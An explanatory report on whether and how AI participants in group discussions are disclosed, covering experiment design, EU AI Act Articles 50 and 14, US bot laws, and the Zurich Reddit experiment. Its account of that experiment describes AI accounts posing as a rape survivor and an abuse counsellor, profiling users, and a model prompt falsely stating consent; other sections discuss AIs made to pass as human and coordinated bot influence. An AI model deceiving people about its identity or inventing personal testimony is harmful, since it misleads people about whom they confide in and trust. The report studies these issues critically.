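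In a disclosure experiment, the fourth member could hold private facts that point to the best city in some groups and to a worse one in others. The researchers should separately vary whether it recommends a city or only reports its facts, because Zercher's experiment changed the facts and the recommendation together. The main drawback of a hidden profile is that each group makes only one decision.

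Ranking tasks give a finer score. In a survival exercise, group members imagine they have crashed in a frozen wilderness and rank the salvaged items by usefulness, and the researchers compare their ranking with an expert's. If the expert ranks four items 1, 2, 3, 4 and the group ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, two items are each off by one place, which gives an error score of 2. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* used such a task. But advice on a ranking can be partly right, which makes it harder to define when a group has followed or rejected it. Survival exercises are also well known, and the expert's answers may be in a language model's training data, so it would be safer to write a new exercise.

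For any of these tasks, the researchers should record each member's private answer before and after the discussion, and the group's joint answer. Comparing the private answers shows whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. Suppose that all three people privately answer "no", the group answers "yes" after the fourth member argues for it, and two of the people then privately answer "no" again. Those two went along with the group's answer without believing it. If disclosure makes a machine easier to contradict, as the research on conformity suggests, it should reduce cases like this more than cases where people changed their minds.

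People who answer before seeing advice sometimes over-rely on it less, so collecting first answers might make the experiment understate over-reliance in ordinary meetings. The researchers can check by asking for first answers on a random half of the questions and comparing the group's joint answers on the two halves.

### Matching speed and style

An AI that replies in two seconds with four perfect paragraphs won't pass as a person, even if researchers present it as one. In the *Social Blindspot* experiment, the AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds, with some random variation, and had a 50% chance of writing something each time, or about 12 messages in a ten-minute discussion. It could not send more than three messages in a row, and it wrote casually with occasional small mistakes. In a pilot, 15 people rated the AI teammates' humanness at 5.43 out of 7 on average.

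The matching was still imperfect, since the AIs wrote longer messages than people did. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* that a computer could tell AI teammates from human ones very accurately by their behaviour in the chat, although people could not. An AI that people take for human may therefore still act quite differently from a human.

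These differences in style do not undermine the label effect, because the same AI takes part whether the group is told it is a human or an AI. For this comparison, researchers need to match the AI's style to a human's only to make the "human" label believable. Similarly, a person labeled as an AI should not mention things that would reveal she is human, such as her children.

Matching the AI's speed and style to a human's changes the behaviour effect, since speed and fluency are part of how an AI acts. If the researchers slow the AI down and add spelling mistakes, the experiment measures the effect of an AI that few organisations would use. A sensible compromise is to match speed and style in the main experiment and add some groups with a disclosed AI that replies at its normal speed and length.

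The AI's instructions should also be the same under both labels. In a concealed group, a participant may ask the fourth member whether it is a bot. If the AI is told to deny this in the concealed groups but not in the disclosed ones, the two kinds of group are no longer working with the same AI. The researchers could ask all participants not to discuss their identities, and have the AI respond to such questions by returning to the task.

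A language model given the same instructions in every group can still behave differently, because it responds to how people treat it. The bot in the 2019 experiment became less cooperative when people distrusted it. To measure how much of the label effect comes from this feedback, the researchers could add a version in which the fourth member posts the same prewritten arguments in every group.

### Checking what the members believed

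Researchers need to know whether participants noticed the label and whether they believed it. A question such as "What did we tell you about the fourth member?" tests only whether they noticed the label. To test belief, the *Social Blindspot* experiment asked participants to mark each teammate as "Human", "AI" or "Not sure".

People believe labels more readily in some settings than in others. Gallegos and colleagues found that 94.6% of participants who saw a label on a message believed it. People seem much more suspicious in conversations without labels. Participants in the study by Yan and colleagues judged 32% of AI teammates to be AIs, but also 28% of human teammates. Their detection sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they told AI from human participants, was 0.12, where 0 is chance.

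This suspicion makes the experiment less sensitive. Suppose 91% of people who hear "AI" believe it, as in the bargaining experiment, and 30% of people in the other groups suspect an AI anyway. The label then changes the beliefs of only 61% of people. If believing that a member is an AI lowers accuracy by 10 points, the measured difference will be about 6 points. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 2.7 times as many people, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference (1 / 0.61² ≈ 2.7).

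The 30% may be too high, because someone who never doubted her teammates during the discussion might start to doubt them when she sees "AI" as an option. Researchers should therefore ask about AI at the very end, after an open question about whether anything seemed odd.

Yan and colleagues found that people judged whether someone was an AI by speed, fluency and signs of a script, which were only weakly related to the truth. In *Label Over Logic*, some people who saw a "human" label suspected an AI because the comments were too polished, and some who saw an "AI" label suspected a human because of typos or emotional language. Participants in an all-human group may therefore suspect that a fast, careful typist is an AI.

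Excluding people who did not believe the label may bias the results, because their beliefs may depend on how the discussion went. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit artworks they like to humans, whatever the source. According to the paper, ratings and guesses about the source will be linked whichever question comes first. Group members might similarly decide that a helpful participant must be human. Excluding the doubters from the "AI" groups would then remove the people who got on best with the AI, making disclosure look more harmful than it was.

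The main comparison should therefore include every participant, grouped by the label the researchers assigned. A second calculation can divide the measured difference by the share of people whose beliefs the label changed. In the example, 6.1 points divided by 0.61 gives the original 10 points. This calculation is valid only if the label works entirely by changing beliefs about who the member is.

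The human participants may also be using AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 45% of online participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. It also cites research in which up to 24% of people used a language model after being asked not to. If the person in the "human" cell pastes in a chatbot's arguments, the two rows of the design become more alike, and the behaviour effect shrinks.

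Disabling paste helps prevent participants from using AI themselves, and so does running live sessions by video, though live sessions cost more and may reveal which groups have an AI member. Researchers can also remind participants not to use AI, but Rilla and colleagues warn that a prominent reminder can make them more suspicious. In a disclosure experiment, that suspicion could be a worse problem than participants' use of AI.

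### How many groups the experiment needs

Researchers choose the number of participants based on the smallest effect they want to detect. For a label, Cohen's *d* of 0.3 is a reasonable guess. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice with a human label as more empathic (*d* = 0.27) and more reliable (*d* = 0.28) than advice with an AI label. But these were ratings of written advice, and a label's effect on a group's decisions could easily be smaller.

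Suppose that the researchers want 80% power, meaning that the experiment would detect a real effect of this size 80% of the time. For a comparison of two conditions, or arms, with the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each arm is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 2 × 7.85 / 0.09 ≈ 175

This formula assumes that everyone's answers are independent. People who have just talked to each other tend to give similar answers, so three people from one group provide less information than three strangers. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity, as the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. The researchers multiply the number of people by:

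1 + (people per group − 1) × intraclass correlation

With three people per group and a within-group correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.4, so the experiment needs about 245 people in each arm, or 82 groups. If the outcome is a single joint decision per group, as in a hidden-profile task, each group counts only once, and the experiment needs 175 groups in each arm, or 525 people.

Many group experiments are much smaller than this. Alsobay and colleagues had about 70 groups in each arm, and 31% of the groups without help chose the best city. An experiment of that size has 80% power only if the help raises this figure to about 54%. They found no significant effect on decisions, but the help could still have produced a useful improvement that the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

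Asking each group many questions reduces the number of groups needed. Suppose each group answers 20 yes/no questions and its answers have a correlation of 0.2. The same formula gives a factor of 4.8, so each arm needs 840 decisions, or 42 groups. Each additional question helps less, and each arm always needs at least 35 groups.

Detecting a change in reliance also takes fewer decisions than detecting a change in accuracy. In the invented example, disclosure lowers over-reliance from 50% to 25%, and about 55 independent decisions on wrong advice in each arm would be enough to detect this. Detecting the rise in under-reliance from 15% to 25% would take about 250 decisions on right advice in each arm. When the AI is right 90% of the time, disclosure lowers accuracy from 81.5% to 75%, and detecting that would take about 630 decisions in each arm. This is another reason to plant plenty of errors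 and calculate accuracy afterwards.

To test whether the label affects an AI more than a person, the researchers have to compare two differences, each with its own error, and spread the sample over four cells instead of two. Detecting this interaction at *d* = 0.3 therefore takes about four times as many people in total as a simple comparison, or 1,400 instead of 350 before any allowance for clustering. With groups of three and a within-group correlation of 0.2, that becomes about 1,960 people in 650 groups. An interaction half as large would need four times as many people.

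The bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues shows how hard this is in practice. They aimed for 2,000 people, about 666 groups, to have 90% power to detect an effect of *d* = 0.2. Their comparison of independent AI agents with delegates tested a kind of interaction, and even with 2,234 people in the analysis, they could not quite rule out a difference as large as *d* = 0.2.

Unless the interaction is the main question, it may be better to leave out the cell in which a person is called an AI and spend the money on more groups in the other three.

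### Preregistration and dropout

A disclosure experiment measures many outcomes, including reliance rates, accuracy, private answers, trust and satisfaction. If the label had no effect and the researchers tested ten independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, they would have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, prevents them from choosing the main outcome afterwards. The plan should specify the main comparison, the share of advice that will be wrong and the rules for excluding participants.

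The choice of statistical test can also change the conclusion. Godazgar and colleagues predicted that players would keep more points when they made deals with supposed AIs than with supposed humans. A one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, gave a p-value of 0.044, just under the usual threshold. A two-sided test, which looks for an effect in either direction, gave 0.089. Their plan specified the one-sided test, but they reported both and concluded from the stricter two-sided test that the evidence did not support the prediction.

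Researchers who want to show that disclosure makes no difference should also state in advance the largest difference they would ignore, because a result that is not significant could mean that the experiment was too small.

Group experiments lose people quickly because one person who quits can end the session for everybody. In the bargaining experiment, 233 people left before finishing all ten rounds, 149 of them because somebody else in their group had dropped out. If each person has a 5% chance of leaving, only about 86% of groups of three will finish, so the researchers would have to start with 96 groups to end up with 82.

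Dropout is a bigger problem when it differs between cells. People who dislike working with an AI may leave when they hear the label, so the people left in the disclosed groups would like AI more than average. Researchers should report how many people left each cell and when. If people leave some cells much more often than others, random assignment no longer protects the comparison between those who remain.

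People would also wait longer for a group with a human fourth member, because it needs four people online at once, while a group with an AI needs only three. Impatient people would therefore be more likely to leave the human groups. The researchers can avoid this by gathering four people for every group before assigning its condition. In the AI groups, the fourth person would do a different task alone.

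Exclusion rules can cause the same bias. *Social Blindspot* excluded 67 people who wrote too little in the discussion. People in groups with AI teammates programmed to be contrarian felt less safe speaking up. If a contrarian AI silenced some people completely, the rule removed the people the AI had affected most. Rules based on what people did before they met the group, such as failing a comprehension quiz, do not have this problem.

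### Consent and debriefing

Participants cannot give fully informed consent to concealment, because telling them about the AI would end the concealment. Researchers usually ask for consent to the task without saying that a member may be an AI, then explain this afterwards. An ethics board reviews the plan first. In the *Social Blindspot* experiment, participants learned at the end that some teammates had been AIs and why the researchers had hidden this. They also received contact details and sources of support, and nobody complained.

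Calling a person an AI is also a deception, though it may seem more harmless. Godazgar and colleagues limited it by telling participants the truth about how they would be paid and what their choices would lead to. Afterwards, everyone learned that all the players had been human. The design described here should do at least this much. Because participants may leave believing a wrong answer that a fluent teammate was set up to defend, the debriefing should give the right answers as well as the identity of the fourth member. A person who unknowingly argued for wrong answers because of a misleading briefing needs to be told this too.

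The consent form can tell participants that the researchers will withhold some information until the end. It can also say that participants may interact with people or computer programs, but this could raise suspicion in every condition. The researchers could test both wordings in a pilot and use the more informative one if it barely changes what participants believe. In a controversial experiment on a Reddit forum, members argued with undisclosed AI accounts and were given no consent form.

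Participants should be able to withdraw their data after the debriefing. People who learn that the researchers misled them may withdraw more often than people who heard the truth, which would create another difference between the cells, so the researchers should count these withdrawals separately. Debriefing can also affect later research, because someone who learns that a friendly teammate was an AI may look for one in her next study. Researchers who recruit repeatedly from the same website should therefore expect suspicion to grow, and should exclude anyone who has taken part in a similar experiment.

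## When must, or should, an AI participant be disclosed?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required that people who interact directly with an AI system be told they are dealing with an AI. According to the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, they must be told in a "clear and distinguishable manner", no later than their first interaction with the system.

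The duty falls on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The duty has two exceptions. Providers need not tell people what would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. The duty also doesn't apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public can use them to report a crime.

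According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), published for consultation in May, the rule is meant to help people make informed decisions about what the system tells them, avoid over-relying on it and adjust their trust accordingly. Telling people is enough to achieve the first aim, but the other two depend on how people react. The experiments on disclosure give little reason to expect better-adjusted trust. Labels hardly changed how much people believed a written argument, and in the cooperation games they made people warier of a partner that was more cooperative than a human. An identical notice on every contribution also can't help anyone tell which ones are right.

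The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act just before the rule took effect, postponing several other duties but not this one. Under Article 50, it gave extra time only to providers of systems already on the market that generate text, images, audio or video. They have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output, but a person in a conversation can't see these marks.

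The Commission approved its final guidelines on 20 July 2026. They would apply only after formal adoption in all languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), but Article 50 applied from August. The draft also describes the guidelines as non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

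### An AI in a group discussion

Article 50(1) does not mention groups, but it almost certainly covers an AI that takes part in one. The European Commission's test has four parts: the system must be an AI, it must be designed for a two-way exchange, it must communicate with people itself, and the people must be real. An AI that posts in a committee's chat and answers the members meets all four. The Commission's draft lists bots on social networks among its examples, and Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, argues that a single exchange between a bot and a person is enough.

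Each member has to be told, so a greeting at the start of the chat would probably not be enough for someone who joins 20 minutes later. A permanent "AI" badge beside the name would solve this. The draft rules out relying only on terms and conditions, on vague words such as "assistant", or on technical statements such as "this system uses LLMs".

The exception for obvious cases is harder to apply. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* that companies generally need no extra notice for internal assistants that help trained staff with matters such as personnel or purchasing. But the Commission's draft counts a human profile picture as evidence that an AI's nature is not obvious. A company could probably rely on the exception for a purchasing program that its buyers have been trained to use, but probably not if the program has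 a human name and portrait and makes small talk. People in chat experiments could barely tell AI teammates from human ones, so a provider that makes its AI write like a colleague will struggle to show that the AI's nature is obvious.

| How the AI contributes | Does Article 50(1) require a notice to the group? |
|---|---|
| It posts in the group's chat under a human name | Yes |
| Trained staff question an internal assistant that is plainly software | Probably not, because it is obvious |
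| A member asks a chatbot privately and pastes its argument into the chat as her own | No, because a person passes the argument on |
| A program gives the group a score, and nobody can reply to it | No, because there is no exchange |
| Researchers add an AI that they built only for an experiment | Probably not, because the Act excludes such systems |

The third row describes what may be the most common way for an AI to influence a committee without the members' knowledge. The chatbot's provider has met its duty to disclose, because the member who asked knows it is an AI. Her colleagues then hear the chatbot's argument as hers, backed by her reputation. A committee that wants to know when this happens needs its own disclosure rule.

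Another gap is that Article 50(1) places no duty on organisations that use somebody else's AI, which the Act calls deployers. A company that bought a clearly labelled AI and removed the label might count as a provider if it ran the system under its own name. Deployers do have to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. This duty could cover some political bots, if a comment in an argument counts as informing the public.

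### Automation bias in the law

Article 14 of the AI Act explicitly names automation bias. It covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must design these systems so that their overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output, and can disregard or override that output.

Article 14 creates a duty to make good oversight possible, but it does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors. Overseers can have the means to catch errors and still miss them. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a warning made people check more but did not improve their choices. Article 14 also names only over-reliance, so providers can more easily ignore the problem of overseers rejecting the system's correct advice.

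The Article has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have verified it separately. That makes it harder for either person to leave the checking to the other.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's Omnibus moved the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Systems on sale before those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also softened a duty to train staff, so organisations must now take measures to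 support their staff's knowledge of AI, where previously they had to ensure that it was sufficient.

If an AI joins a European hiring panel's discussion, its provider must already make sure the members know it is an AI. But if a program scores the applicants, its provider has until December 2027 to design it to guard against over-reliance. Most experiments on automation bias have studied something closer to the scoring program.

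### Laws elsewhere

Bot laws outside Europe are mostly narrower. California's has applied since July 2019. As enacted, it prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. The law covers only public-facing sites and apps, so it would not apply to an AI in a company's private meeting. Nor would it apply to a bot that argued about immigration on a public forum without trying to sell anything or sway an election.

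Utah's law, in force since May 2024 and amended in 2025, covers businesses that use generative AI to deal with consumers. They must disclose the AI if a customer clearly asks whether she is talking to a person. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors, must disclose it unprompted in high-risk interactions. A colleague on a committee is not a customer, so neither state's law requires much disclosure in group decisions.

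### The Reddit experiment

The best-known case of undisclosed AI in a real discussion was an experiment by University of Zurich researchers on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta", which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion.

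From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and neither the moderators nor the members knew that these were AI-written. One account posed as a male survivor of rape, another as a counsellor for abuse victims, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, a second model read the poster's earlier messages and guessed details such as their age, gender, ethnicity and politics so that the reply could be tailored. The instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

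The researchers told the moderators afterwards, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. In a draft summary, the researchers reported that tailored comments earned deltas 18% of the time, untailored ones 17%, and comments from a model trained on the forum's successful replies 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. They concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, and said that no member had voiced a suspicion that the comments came from an AI.

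The comparison favours the AI because many human comments on such a forum are quick reactions, while the researchers' system wrote several replies to each post and submitted the best. The invented life stories are a bigger problem. A poster who changes her mind about sexual violence after hearing from a supposed survivor has accepted false testimony, and the experiment can't show how many deltas depended on such stories. None of its conditions labelled the comments as AI-written, so it also provides no estimate of the effect of disclosure. Still, the closeness of the 18% and 17% figures suggests that profiling people from their old posts added little.

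The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule but argued that the topic was important enough to justify the experiment, that telling members about the AI would have made it impossible, and that a person had checked every comment for harm before it was posted. The moderators replied that nobody had agreed to be a subject, and that members came to the forum to talk to people. They pointed out that OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness using posts from the same forum, without placing any AI comments in it. They also said that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to their ethics committee, which had reviewed a different approach.

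That committee had only advisory powers. In 2024 it had called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It first said that blocking publication would be disproportionate to the value of the findings, and later reported that the researchers had decided not to publish. It also promised to review studies more strictly and to contact online communities beforehand. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. Casey Fiesler, who studies research ethics at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

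Part of the defence is reasonable. Raters in a laboratory have no stake in the opinion they are judging, so the moderators' preferred alternative would answer a slightly different question. But the researchers could have recruited people who agreed to debate on a similar site where some accounts might be AI, and told them the rest afterwards. That experiment would have been less natural, but nobody would have confided in a fictional trauma counsellor without agreeing to take part in research.

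Article 50 would probably not have prevented this. It did not apply at the time, and the AI Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Under the European Commission's draft, for example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation need not disclose the AI. It is arguable whether a public forum still counts as a research setting. The clearest protections were the forum's own rule and the ethics review, and the researchers went ahead despite both.

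### Reasons to disclose

The argument from consent is that people decide how much to say, and how hard to try, partly based on who they think they are talking to. Someone may describe an assault to a fellow survivor but not to a program. Someone else may spend an hour trying to change another member's mind, and that hour is wasted if the other member doesn't have one. People on anonymous forums accept not knowing who anybody is, which a defender of concealment could cite, but they accept it only within limits. Members of r/changemyview, for example, had a written rule against undisclosed AI.

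Disclosure also helps keep committees accountable. Suppose a housing panel rejects an applicant because of a point that "Anna" raised, and the applicant appeals. The panel has to trace where the point came from and ask someone to justify it. If nobody knows that Anna is an AI, the panel will treat her contribution as a colleague's considered view. But disclosure alone gives the applicant nobody to question. It could even give the members an excuse, since people in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues readily assigned the AI a share of the blame for wrong decisions. The panel also needs a named person who answers for whatever it adopts from the AI.

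The strongest argument for disclosure concerns organised influence, because agreement among several people is evidence only if they made up their minds separately. Suppose people argue for a claim 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. An undecided reader who sees five independent people argue for it should become about 88% confident. If the five accounts are copies of one honest participant, they count as one voice, and she should be only 60% confident. If their operator would have argued for the claim whether or not it was true, she should stay at 50%.

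Running five accounts by hand takes work, but a program can run five hundred. Labelling the accounts as AI would not tell readers that one operator controls them, and readers might take them for separate systems that reached the same conclusion. To protect a group from this kind of influence, disclosure therefore has to say who runs the AI as well as that it is AI. The same applies to people, since five commenters paid by one company mislead a forum in much the same way.

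### Reasons not to rely on disclosure

Labelling an adviser as an AI can lead a group to discount it even when it is nearly always right, and in a hospital the resulting mistakes could harm patients who had no part in the discussion. This is a serious argument for concealment, but it holds only if whoever hides the AI knows that it is more accurate than the group on the questions the group will face. An organisation with that evidence could show it to the group instead. Concealment is also risky, because members who discover it may start to doubt their other colleagues.

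People also can't tell from a label how accurate an AI is. An AI that is right 95% of the time would carry the same label as one that is right 55% of the time. People may eventually stop noticing the label, and the European Commission warns in its draft that overly intrusive notices lead to "banner blindness". But the experiments by Jiang and colleagues suggest that groups can't learn how good an AI is unless they know which contributions are its own.

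The hardest objection is that people who want to deceive will not comply. Anyone who can run a language model on their own computer can delete the instruction to disclose. Partial compliance may even help them. If 20 of a forum's 100 accounts are AI and none are labelled, any given account has a 20% chance of being an AI. If 15 of the 20 operators add labels, only 5 of the remaining 85 accounts are AI, or about 6%. Members would be right to trust unlabelled accounts more, and the five operators with the worst intentions would benefit.

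A rule still leaves fewer hidden accounts than before, and it gives platforms and authorities grounds to act against those they find. Software can sometimes find hidden accounts that people miss. During the Zurich experiment, Reddit's systems shut down more than half of the researchers' accounts, although no member had complained. A forum could go further by requiring members to prove that they are people, but that would deter some of those who need anonymity, including real survivors of abuse. A committee has a much easier task, because it decides who gets an account. The main risk is that a member consults a chatbot without telling the others, and the committee can ask members to say when they have done so.

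### Disclosure with a track record

Committees can address the problem of accuracy by publishing the AI's track record alongside its identity. Suppose a charity's grants committee keeps a record of the AI's advice and finds that it was right on 46 of 50 questions about budgets and 11 of 20 about whether a project would reach its goals. The members then have a reason to listen to it about budgets and to trust their own judgement more about goals. They should also see how uncertain these figures are, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97% for budgets and from 34% to 74% for goals.

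A committee that publishes its AI's error rate should also record its members' error rates on the same questions. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a model make mistakes often abandoned it for a human who made larger ones, and publishing only the AI's error rate invites the same reaction. Few committees would welcome recording their members' errors, and many never find out which of their decisions were right. The AI's record also becomes much less useful when the supplier replaces the model, as suppliers often do within months.

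A group can also agree in advance to read some contributions without names. Each member, including the AI, submits a written view. The members read them all, record their own judgements, and only then learn who wrote what. Everyone has consented to an AI taking part, and nobody can discount an argument because of its source before considering it. But a source's reliability is sometimes good evidence, so members should be free to revise their judgements once they see the names. The process also takes longer, so it suits a yearly choice of grants better than a ward round.
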